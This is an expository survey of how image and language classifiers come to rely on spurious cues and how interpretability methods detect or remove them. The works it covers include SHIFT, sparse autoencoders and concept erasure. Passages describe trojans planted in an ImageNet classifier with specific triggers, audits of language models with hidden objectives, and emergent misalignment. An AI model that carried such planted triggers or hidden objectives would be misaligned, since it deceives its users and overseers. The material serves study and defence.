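The networks did very well on held-out X-rays from the same sources. On X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, they lost half their predictive performance. DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish data to make a better training set, since the positive and negative images came from one region. But networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on X-rays from their own source and badly on the other data.

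In this case an ordinary external test revealed the failure, and heatmaps then helped to explain it. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, image borders and the letters marking the left or right side of the body. To test whether the letters affected the predictions, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The swap divided the positive image's predicted odds of COVID by about 280 and multiplied the negative image's odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much as the letter swap did, and only four raised the negative image's odds as much.

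The external test could also miss some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can learn to recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, and can still do so on images from other hospitals. If either property is correlated with COVID in both the training and external data, a network can use it as a shortcut and still pass the external test. They concluded that genuine signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. Looking inside the network has an advantage here, because testing at another hospital can't expose a cue that stays reliable there.

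Another approach is to search the data for shortcuts instead of examining the diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes separate networks that each check for one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a "detective" can distinguish positive from negative cases, the data set contains that shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method shows which shortcuts are available to a network, but not which ones a given network uses, and it covers only the properties someone has thought to check.

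### Cues inherited from foundation models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained once on broad data. If that network relies on a wrong cue, every classifier built on it may too. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such cues in models trained without task labels.

They built a COVID classifier on PubMedCLIP, a medical foundation model, using X-rays from the same online repository and the same American institution. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6 per cent. It classified every American X-ray correctly, but its accuracy on the repository's images was 75.2 per cent, and it wrongly detected COVID in 40 per cent of the repository's patients without the disease. Anyone who had recorded each image's source could have found this gap by scoring the sources separately.

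Kauffmann and colleagues also found the reason without using that record. Their method, BiLRP, takes two images that the model represents as similar and divides the similarity among pairs of features, one from each image. For pairs of COVID patients, much of the similarity came from written annotations on both X-rays. BiLRP doesn't need diagnostic labels either, so researchers could apply it to a foundation model before building a classifier on it.

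The wrong cue also depended on the training method. CLIP, which learns to match images with text, represented two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the corner. SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which learn to match different crops of one image, relied on the truck itself. In pictures of fish, however, all three models responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish.

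A heatmap over pixels works best for cues that have a location. Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which compares each new image with stored images of defect-free products. Its heatmaps mostly highlighted the defects, but some relevance was scattered over the background. The researchers then added a step that converts the image to frequencies and back, which left the predictions unchanged but let them assign relevance to frequencies as well as pixels. Much of the scattered relevance came from high frequencies, which carry very fine detail. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had earlier found some reliance on wrong cues in every anomaly detector it examined.

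### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

The discoveries described so far came from heatmaps. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) instead searched the network's internal features, across all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the most widely used collection of labelled photographs.

Their classifier's last layer before the output has 2,048 units. For an image $x$, let $\phi(x)$ be the list of their activations, and let $w_k$ be the list of weights that connect them to class $k$. Neuhaus and colleagues multiply the two lists entry by entry:

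$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$$

The entries of $\psi_k(x)$ add up to the score for class $k$, apart from a constant. This weighting removes any unit that varies a lot but has no influence on the class. They then apply principal component analysis to the training images of that class, which finds the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ along which $\psi_k$ varies most. If $\bar\psi_k$ is the average over those images, component $l$ contributes

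$$\alpha_l(x) = s_l \; v_l^{\top}\big(\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\big)$$

to the score, where $s_l$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$ and the rest measures how far the image lies from the average in that direction. The contributions of all the components, plus a constant, add up exactly to the score. So a component is an internal feature with a known effect on the answer, which a probe can't offer.

A person then has to say what each component represents. For each of the 128 components with the most variance, the software starts from a plain grey image and alters it to make the component's contribution as large as possible. It keeps the ten components whose altered images the classifier assigns to the class with the most confidence. For each of these, a labeller sees the altered image, the five training photographs with the highest contribution, and heatmaps for the component. The labeller marks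 the component as spurious if all of them centre on something other than the object. Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours altogether. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components remained, in 233 classes.

One of them, for hummingbirds, responds to bird feeders, which are clearly visible in about 15 per cent of the hummingbird training photographs. Others link graffiti with freight cars and eucalyptus leaves with koalas. An earlier method that examined single units missed all three.

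To test the components, Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs that contain only the spurious feature. They sorted nine million images from another collection by $\alpha_l$ and looked near the top for pictures with a feeder but no hummingbird. Four different classifiers labelled many of these as hummingbirds, including some pictures of bees on a feeder, even though ImageNet has a "bee" class. The analysis had used only one of the four, so the fault seems to come largely from the training photographs. A held-out ImageNet test would probably not reveal this, because its feeders usually appear with hummingbirds.

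### Planting a cue to see who finds it

Success stories can't show how often a method misses a cue. For that, researchers need networks in which they planted the cue themselves.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on pictures that showed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network could then tell sky from bamboo with 97 per cent accuracy in pictures without an animal, so it had learned the backgrounds. All 15 heatmap methods gave weight to the background. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the heatmaps scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against one version of the expected map, but two methods scored below 0.1 against a stricter version.

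The same team asked 54 people to rate whether a company should sell a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With a normal classifier, the median ratings for three heatmap methods were 4, 4 and 3. With a classifier that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps for this classifier highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended selling it.

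These participants could at least see the wrong cue in the pictures. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) considered an engineer who has never heard of the cue. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a background blur to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs. They counted a network as spurious if adding the cue switched its answer to the class associated with that cue in more than 85 per cent of cases, and as normal if it did so in fewer than 10 per cent.

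When the image contained the tag, heatmaps from the spurious networks highlighted it. But heatmaps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, often highlighted it too. For hand X-rays, the similarity between the normal networks' heatmaps and a map of the tag alone was 0.46 to 0.61, compared with 0.65 to 0.81 for the spurious networks. An engineer using these heatmaps could easily mistake a normal network for a spurious one. None of the heatmap methods reliably detected the blur.

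An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues found that the heatmaps gave no conclusive warning in this case. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may be effective even when the cue is unknown. The disagreement may be partly about whether the engineer has a normal network for comparison. On untagged hand X-rays, three of the four heatmap methods produced only weakly similar maps for spurious and normal networks, so comparing the maps could show a difference, but an engineer with a single network can't make that comparison.

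The 2022 experiments also included TCAV, which works on internal features. The user supplies examples of a concept, such as hospital tags, and TCAV finds the direction in the activations that separates them from other images. It then measures how much a small step in that direction raises the score for a class. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. It was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, TCAV's results did not distinguish the spurious networks from the normal ones.

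Two hundred people then rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale, and about half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues and left the other group uninformed. These were the median ratings:

| What participants saw | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Spurious, not told | Spurious, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
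| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Explanations made people more doubtful about the spurious classifier, with median ratings of 3, compared with 4 for predictions alone. But the median fell below the neutral point only for people who had TCAV and knew what to look for. So the study supports using internal features to confirm a suspected cue, if the cue is visible, but offers little support for using them to find an unsuspected one.

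### Making the network draw its own triggers

All of these methods need either images that contain the cue or a name for it, but feature synthesis needs neither. It starts from noise or an image generator and searches for a picture that pushes the network strongly towards a chosen answer. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such pictures help people find planted cues.

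Researchers trained 12 trojans into an ImageNet classifier. A trojan is a planted rule that makes the network give a wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that makes the network label any picture "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as a jaguar-skin texture over the whole image, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that makes the network answer "cicada". The classifier's accuracy on images without a trigger fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

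Before trying synthesis, the researchers tested 16 heatmap methods on an easy version of the task, using images that already contained a patch. They measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's location and compared it with a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector.

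In the main experiment, 1,000 people saw pictures from one of nine synthesis methods, or from all nine together, and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. People averaged no more than 50 per cent correct with any single method, and no method worked for the style triggers. The methods that visualised internal units did worse than those that visualised the output unit directly. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually activates a pattern across many units, and that the units most strongly connected to an answer often respond to irrelevant things. The internal features that failed here were single units. Neuhaus and colleagues avoided this problem by using combinations of units.

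A follow-up contest produced better results, although the style triggers remained hard to find. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report a new record on the 12 known triggers, where the best earlier method had reached 49 per cent. Two entries identified all four of the network's secret object triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of these entries, TextCAVs, is a relative of TCAV that needs a concept's name but no example images. Its creator had a language model list many concepts, then ranked them by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to each one than a clean network was. So an internal method can find an unsuspected cue if it tests enough candidates, but this one relied on a clean network for comparison.

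Real faults may be harder to find than planted trojans, because training on a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer. According to the 2023 study, which describes this limitation, interpretability tools had found comparatively few previously unknown faults. Audits of language models with planted hidden objectives now use a similar design.

### Dictionaries of candidate cues

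Sparse autoencoders could supply the list of candidates that TCAV lacks, since they produce internal features before anyone has named them. *Position* (2025) argues for using them to discover unknowns. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained them on the representations of foundation models in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. Ten features recovered up to 87.8 per cent of the original performance on downstream tasks, and a language model could describe features in words. A person could read a list that short, but the study did not test whether it would expose a wrong cue.

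Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, come closer to such a test. They used CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, in a setting where a spurious feature was correlated with the diagnosis, and automatically picked out an autoencoder's spurious features. Training the classifier not to rely on those features brought its worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst) about as high as it could go. The automated method had evidently found features that mattered. But the researchers already knew the setting contained a wrong cue, so the result is weaker evidence that the method would expose a cue nobody had suspected.

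Naming a feature inside a network does not show that the network relies on it, and neither does a successful probe. Fel and colleagues give the example of a system that screens job applications. An application may mention the candidate's gender, but whether that affects the score depends on the system's computation. They measure reliance by altering the feature inside the network and recording how the output changes, which is close to ablation.

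### From a cue to its cost

Confirming that a network relies on a cue doesn't show how much accuracy it will lose when the cue stops helping. Kauffmann and colleagues measured the loss for several of the cues they had found. When they put a logo on every truck picture, so that logos no longer helped to identify the type of truck, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent. They also kept only the fish pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes, so that recognising people no longer helped. Accuracy then fell by 3.6 points with SimCLR and by 7.5 points with BarlowTwins, although the heatmaps had led to the same diagnosis for both models.

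The defect detector's performance fell far more, after a change that should have been harmless. Kauffmann and colleagues switched to better software for shrinking the images, which smooths away very fine detail. The share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent. The frequency analysis had suggested that such a change might be dangerous, but they had to run the test to learn how large the effect was.

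Neuhaus and colleagues score a classifier by how well it separates photographs of hummingbirds from photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and do the same for 99 other spurious features. The score is an AUC-ROC, the chance that a random test photograph of the class gets a higher probability for that class than a random photograph of the spurious feature alone. It averaged 0.63 for the classifier they had analysed. For ConvNeXt-L, a more accurate network, it was 0.80, or 0.91 after additional training on a larger set of photographs. The researchers kept only spurious-feature photographs that at least two of their four classifiers got wrong, so the scores are useful for comparing classifiers but not for estimating how often a classifier will mistake an empty feeder for a hummingbird in practice.

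## Does deleting a spurious feature inside a network make it generalise better?

Someone who knows that network A relies on the spurious feature $s$ can delete it by fixing $s$ at 0. The network outputs the sign of $c + 3s$, so it then follows $c$. Its accuracy falls from 98 to 90 per cent on data like the training data, but it no longer drops to 50 per cent when $s$ becomes uninformative. Anyone who chose between the two versions by their accuracy on held-out data like the training data would therefore keep the spurious feature.

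In a real network nobody has labelled $s$, and the units that carry it may also carry $c$, so deleting them could damage both. There may also be a second spurious cue, $t$. A network that outputs the sign of $c + 2t + 4s$ follows $s$, but after $s$ is deleted it will follow $t$, which may be no more reliable.

### Finding the features that matter

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed a way to find and delete such features in language models. They tested it on Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. They began by training sparse autoencoders on the activations of the main components in every layer. For a list of activations $\mathbf{x}$, the autoencoder gives

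$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \big(f_1\mathbf{v}_1 + f_2\mathbf{v}_2 + \dots + f_n\mathbf{v}_n\big) + \mathbf{e}$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a feature, one of the $n$ fixed directions in the autoencoder's dictionary, and $f_i$ is its strength on this input, which is zero for most features. The list $\mathbf{b}$ is constant. The error term $\mathbf{e}$ is the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of their variance. Marks and colleagues keep the error term in the calculation, so the two sides of the equation are equal and the decomposition doesn't change the network's output. They can then treat each feature as a component of the network and measure the effect of altering it.

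To do this they choose a number $m$ that summarises the network's output. In one of their examples the network has to continue "The teacher" with a verb, and $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". They compare this clean input with a patch input, "The teachers". If $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation of some component, its indirect effect is the change in $m$ when they run the network on the clean input but set $\mathbf{a}$ to the value it has on the patch input:

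$$\text{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid do(\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{a}_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

This measures the effect of activation patching. A feature that detects plural nouns should have a large indirect effect here, because setting it to the value it takes for "teachers" makes the network more likely to predict "are".

Measuring every indirect effect exactly would take a separate run for each of many thousands of features, so the researchers estimate them. The cheapest estimate, attribution patching, multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which $m$ changes with $\mathbf{a}$:

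$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_{\mathbf{a}} m \big|_{\mathbf{a}_{\text{clean}}} \,(\mathbf{a}_{\text{patch}} - \mathbf{a}_{\text{clean}})$$

Two forward passes through the network and one backward pass give this estimate for all components at once. But it assumes that $m$ keeps changing at the same rate all the way from one value to the other. A more accurate estimate uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient at ten points along the way:

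$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \frac{g_0 + g_1 + \dots + g_9}{10}\,(\mathbf{a}_{\text{patch}} - \mathbf{a}_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient at the point $k$ tenths of the way from the patch value back to the clean value.

Suppose that $m = \max(0, a - 1)$ and that $a$ goes from 0 to 3, so the true effect is 2. Attribution patching uses the gradient at $a = 0$, which is 0, so it estimates no effect and would miss the component. Integrated gradients average the gradient over ten points. The gradient is 1 at seven of them and 0 at the rest, so the estimate is $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$. In Pythia-70M, attribution patching usually gave good estimates but underestimated effects in the earliest layers. Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients in their experiments.

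When there is no natural second input to compare with, they replace $\mathbf{a}_{\text{patch}}$ with zero, so the indirect effect is the result of switching the component off. They add up each feature's effects over all positions in a text, average over many texts, and keep the features whose average effect exceeds a chosen threshold in magnitude. They estimate the effects of connections between features similarly and apply another threshold. The features and connections that pass make up the sparse feature circuit.

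A circuit with few features is easy to read but may leave out much of the computation. Marks and colleagues measure this by fixing everything outside the circuit $C$ at its average value. If $m(C)$ is the average result, $m(M)$ is the result for the whole network and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with everything fixed at its average, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

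A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit accounts for all of the network's performance on the task, and 0 means it accounts for none. When the task was choosing singular or plural verbs, feature circuits with fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the performance, whereas circuits of single neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. But the feature circuits included error terms, and deleting those for the network's main stream of activations severely disrupted the network. One circuit, which the researchers kept to 86 components so that they could label it by hand, had a faithfulness of only 0.21. A person may therefore understand each part of such a circuit and still miss most of what the network does.

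### The four steps of SHIFT

Marks and colleagues use these circuits in a method called SHIFT, for a classifier that may be relying on a spurious feature:

1. Find the circuit behind the classifier's correct answers on its own training data. Here $m = -\log C(y \mid x)$, where $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.
2. Have a person inspect every feature in the circuit and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
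3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same data, to restore some of the performance that the ablation cost.

SHIFT doesn't need any labelled examples in which the cue predicts the wrong answer. Nearly all earlier methods for removing spurious features need such examples, and sometimes none exist, as with the COVID X-rays. Marks and colleagues also worry about language models that learn from human approval, because approval and good behaviour may coincide in all of the training data.

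"Sparse Feature Circuits" tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. It trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish professors from nurses. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender perfectly predicted the label. The test data contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

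The circuit contained 67 features. To interpret each one, the researchers looked at passages of general text that activated it strongly, and at the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They deleted one feature because it responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept another because it responded to nursing words such as "RN". In total, they judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant.

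The table gives the results in per cent. Gender accuracy is the share of biographies for which the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50. The last two columns give the average accuracy on the two groups that resemble the training data (male professors and female nurses) and on the two that don't. They can be calculated from the first two columns because the four groups are equally large.

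| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Familiar groups | Unfamiliar groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 93.4 | 73.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Neurons chosen with labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
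| Features chosen with labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 92.8 | 84.2 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

The concept bottleneck classifier's only inputs are measures of how closely a biography resembles each of 20 keywords the researchers chose, such as "hospital" and "tenure". For the two rows "chosen with labels", they used the test data's gender labels to pick the 55 neurons or features that most influenced gender predictions. The oracle is a classifier they trained on balanced data with the correct labels.

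SHIFT raised accuracy on the unfamiliar groups by 60 points and lowered it on the familiar groups by about 7, as we would expect from deleting $s$ from network A. Most of this drop probably comes from losing a helpful cue, not from damage to the useful features, since the oracle does no better on the familiar groups. Accuracy on the unfamiliar groups was still 9 points below the oracle's, though retraining closed most of that gap. The gap may exist because the deletion removed some information about profession or left some about gender.

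Using features rather than neurons made a difference. The researchers had planned to apply SHIFT to neurons as well, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the labels to choose which neurons to delete, accuracy on the worst group reached only 41.5 per cent. Deleting features chosen by a person did as well on profession as deleting features chosen using the labels, and better on the worst group.

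### How hard was the test?

This experiment doesn't really test Marks and colleagues' claim that SHIFT works even if nobody knows the spurious features beforehand, although none of the method's four steps requires that knowledge. Gender is the best-known spurious feature in Bias in Bios, so a person inspecting the circuit knows in advance that it is likely to turn up and needs only to recognise that a feature is about gender. When Adebayo and colleagues gave people explanations of dog-breed classifiers, most ratings fell below neutral only if the people had heard about the possible cues. A feature that responded to, say, a style of writing more common among academics would also be harder to judge than one about gender.

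The cue was also easy to find in the text, because many of the features in the circuit detect gendered pronouns or names. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, repeated the experiment with autoencoders at different places in the network. Profession accuracy was 59 per cent without any deletion and 88 per cent when they deleted features throughout the network, which took 16 autoencoders. But it was still 86 per cent when they deleted features only at the embedding, where the network has looked up each word but hasn't yet combined it with its neighbours. Deleting features there is similar to blanking out words such as "she" in the biographies. A developer who suspected that the network relied on gender could blank out those words without any autoencoders, either as a stress test or as a change to the training data.

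The concept bottleneck, another simple alternative, reached 67.7 per cent accuracy on the worst group. It requires a person to name the properties that should matter, whereas SHIFT requires a person to recognise those that shouldn't. Keywords that distinguish professors from nurses are easy to list, but for skin cancer it might be easier to recognise ink than to list everything that makes a lesion dangerous.

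### Larger models and better dictionaries

Karvonen and colleagues wanted to use SHIFT as a test of autoencoders. To automate it, they replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which read the passages that activated a feature and scored how closely the feature was related to each concept. They then calculated

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

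where the three accuracies are those of the classifier after deletion, the classifier before deletion, and an oracle. In the original experiment, this score would be $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9)$, or about 0.86.

The language model's ratings agreed moderately well with human labels, scoring 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It sometimes rated features as unrelated to a concept when they were related. A newer type of autoencoder, called TopK, also helped. It allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once, and a single one in Pythia-70M brought profession accuracy to 90 per cent, slightly better than the 16 older autoencoders together.

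Karvonen and colleagues also tried Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 30 times as many parameters. Classifiers trained on male professors and female nurses mostly picked up on profession, so the original problem nearly disappeared. With one common training setting, their gender accuracy was below 55 per cent, and the researchers had to change the setting to get a classifier that used both cues. Even then it relied more on profession, so they reversed the task and deleted profession features to improve gender classification. Gender accuracy rose from 64 to 83 per cent, and profession accuracy fell from 86 to 65. For architects and journalists, gender accuracy rose from 69 to 94 per cent and profession accuracy fell from 80 to 55.

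This is evidence that deletion can redirect a classifier in a larger model, but weaker evidence that larger models need deletion for this cue. The figures also come from the best-performing autoencoder tested, which someone without balanced test data couldn't have identified.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) later included the test in a set of eight, under the name spurious correlation removal, and applied it to more than 200 autoencoders. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features at the same time, did best on Gemma-2-2B. Most other types did worse as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000, even when the researchers allowed for the number of features they deleted. They attribute this to large dictionaries splitting one concept into many narrow features. A related problem is absorption, in which a feature misses some of the cases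 it appears to represent because other features have taken them over. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might miss 5 per cent of them. If a feature for female names had such gaps, deleting it would leave information about some female names in the network.

There are now good reasons to distrust these rankings. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, which made it possible to construct a perfect autoencoder for 4,096 of them and compare it with 35 trained ones. When the test deleted ten features, 11 of the trained autoencoders scored higher than the perfect one. When it deleted 500, the rank correlation between the score and a measure of true quality was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse. This may be because the test deletes a fixed number of features. A perfect autoencoder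 needs only one feature for the spurious property, so the other deletions may remove something useful.

On Gemma-2-2B, two of Chanin's four main autoencoders scored worse on the test as training went on, even with only ten deletions. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) similarly reports that a short period of extra training improved several other scores but lowered the one for spurious correlation removal. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the test to evaluate autoencoders.

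Deletion may still work, and an instrumentalist might even welcome this, since a rough dictionary may be good enough to remove the effect of surgical ink. But a successful deletion is weak evidence that someone has found the network's own features, because they may have found a set of directions that happens to include enough of the cue.

A dictionary also has to contain the cue. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used five biographies from Bias in Bios to retrieve similar passages from Pythia-70M's training text, then continued training autoencoders on about eight million tokens (words or pieces of words) of those passages. Deletion with these specialised autoencoders brought accuracy on the worst group to 88.5 per cent, compared with 76.0 per cent for ordinary ones. When the classifier was also retrained, the results were nearly the same, at 89.5 and 89.0 per cent.

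The comparison may be unfair. Muhamed and colleagues chose which features to delete using labels from the balanced data, and chose how many to delete by accuracy on a development set. Their figures for the ordinary autoencoders are identical to those Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement, so part of the 12.5-point improvement could come from the labels.

### Deleting features from image classifiers

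The deletions so far applied to a classifier with two possible answers. Neuhaus and colleagues used the spurious components that they had found in ImageNet's many classes for a method called SpuFix. As each component's contribution $\alpha_l(x)$ is a known part of the class score $f_k(x)$, they can subtract it exactly:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}$$

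Here $S_k$ is the set of spurious components for class $k$. If the bird-feeder component adds 3 to the hummingbird score, SpuFix subtracts the 3, but if the component lowers the score by 1, SpuFix leaves the score unchanged. The method requires no retraining, and no labels once someone has identified the components.

Neuhaus and colleagues also found a way to apply the same components to other classifiers. For each component, they look for the direction in the other classifier's activations that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the training images of the class. If $\tilde\psi_k(x)$ is that classifier's list of weighted activations, the direction is

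$$b_l \propto \sum_{s} \big(\tilde\psi_k(x_s) - \bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big)\, \alpha_l(x_s)$$

They then remove positive contributions along these directions, with a correction for any overlap between them.

Deleting spurious features made the analysed classifier better at separating real members of a class from photographs of the spurious feature alone, raising its average AUC-ROC from 0.630 to 0.763. Its accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 57.4 to 56.8 per cent. Some of the correct answers it lost had relied on the surroundings, because test images for classes such as "balance beam" and "puck" are often cropped so that the object isn't visible.

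Stronger classifiers gained less: ConvNeXt-L rose from 0.803 to 0.819 and BEiT-L from 0.921 to 0.927, with almost no change in accuracy. Additional training on a larger collection of photographs had raised ConvNeXt-L's score far more. That collection has separate classes for some of the spurious objects, such as bird feeders, so training on it encourages a network to distinguish them from hummingbirds.

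The test also favours SpuFix somewhat, because Neuhaus and colleagues used high values of $\alpha_l$ to find the photographs, and SpuFix removes positive values of $\alpha_l$. Feeder photographs that fooled the classifier through some other component would have been less likely to be included. The improvement in the other classifiers is more convincing, because their activations had less influence on which photographs were chosen.

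More recently, *Inside the Visual Mind* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to vision transformers. Its tools, called ViSAE, use 64,000 images and a vocabulary of 16,000 visual concepts to name an autoencoder's features, trace circuits of these concepts through the network, and edit the ones that seem spurious. The researchers tested the editing on Waterbirds, a data set in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. Editing improved worst-group accuracy by 48.2 per cent, which was 23.8 per cent better than existing methods.

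Mila's *Portrait of Praneet Suresh*, a profile of a researcher at the Canadian institute, describes a related project on CLIP. Suppressing autoencoder features improved CLIP's performance on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, though only 10 to 15 per cent of the features could steer the model's output. Researchers already know about the background cue in Waterbirds, just as they know about gender in Bias in Bios. Good results there show that editing can work once someone has recognised the cue, but they are little evidence of how often people would recognise a new one.

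### Erasing a direction and retraining the last layer

Linear concept erasure removes a cue without a dictionary. Given examples with labels for the cue, such as gender, a researcher finds a direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1 that separates the two groups, and removes it from every list of activations:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}$$

Removing one direction is often not enough, because a new linear classifier can still detect gender from what remains. Some methods therefore repeat the process many times. LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) calculates in one step the smallest change that stops any linear classifier from detecting the concept.

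This guarantee is stronger than anything SHIFT offers, but it doesn't help with the training data that Marks and colleagues used. All the professors in that data are male and all the nurses are female, so the labels for gender and profession are identical. Erasing everything that linearly predicts gender would also erase everything that linearly predicts profession, and the classifier could only guess. To find a direction for gender alone, a researcher would need biographies of male nurses and female professors, or other text about men and women. Other text is easy to collect, but the researcher would have to know already that gender is the problem.

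Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed a simpler remedy, which is to retrain only the last layer. A network that relies on the background may still represent the bird well but give the background too much weight in its last layer. They keep the rest of the network as it is and fit a new last layer to a small set of examples in which the cue and the label are unrelated, without having to find, interpret or delete any feature. On standard tests such as Waterbirds, this matched or beat much more elaborate training methods.

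The oracle in the Bias in Bios experiment is close to this method, since it is a new linear classifier trained on the same unchanged language model. It reached 91.9 per cent accuracy on the worst group, against 89.0 for SHIFT with retraining. So when balanced labels are available, retraining the last layer is at least as good in this case and far less work. The argument for SHIFT depends on how often such labels are unavailable. They are clearly available for biographies, since biographies of male nurses are easy to find. For the COVID X-rays, someone would have needed positive and negative images from the same hospitals, which were much harder to get at the start of the pandemic.

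### Removing a direction during training

SHIFT deletes features from a classifier that has already learned to use them. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes unwanted directions while a pretrained language model is learning a narrower task. They use interpretability tools to find directions that correspond to unwanted concepts, then remove these from the activations at every training step with a projection like the one above, so the model has to fit the training data in some other way. Fel and colleagues similarly trained an X-ray classifier not to rely on an autoencoder's spurious features.

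Casademunt and colleagues applied the method to three tasks without changing the training data. One was emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method reduced such answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was learning. This result is more interesting than another success with gender, because the unwanted behaviour appears on questions quite unlike the training data. A person or another model must still decide which directions are unwanted.

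Removing a spurious feature during training may work better than removing it afterwards. A classifier that could use gender during training may never have learned to make full use of profession, and deleting gender afterwards doesn't fix that. The last step of SHIFT supports this, as retraining on the same one-sided data after the deletion raised accuracy on the worst group from 76.0 to 89.0 per cent.

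### When the cue survives

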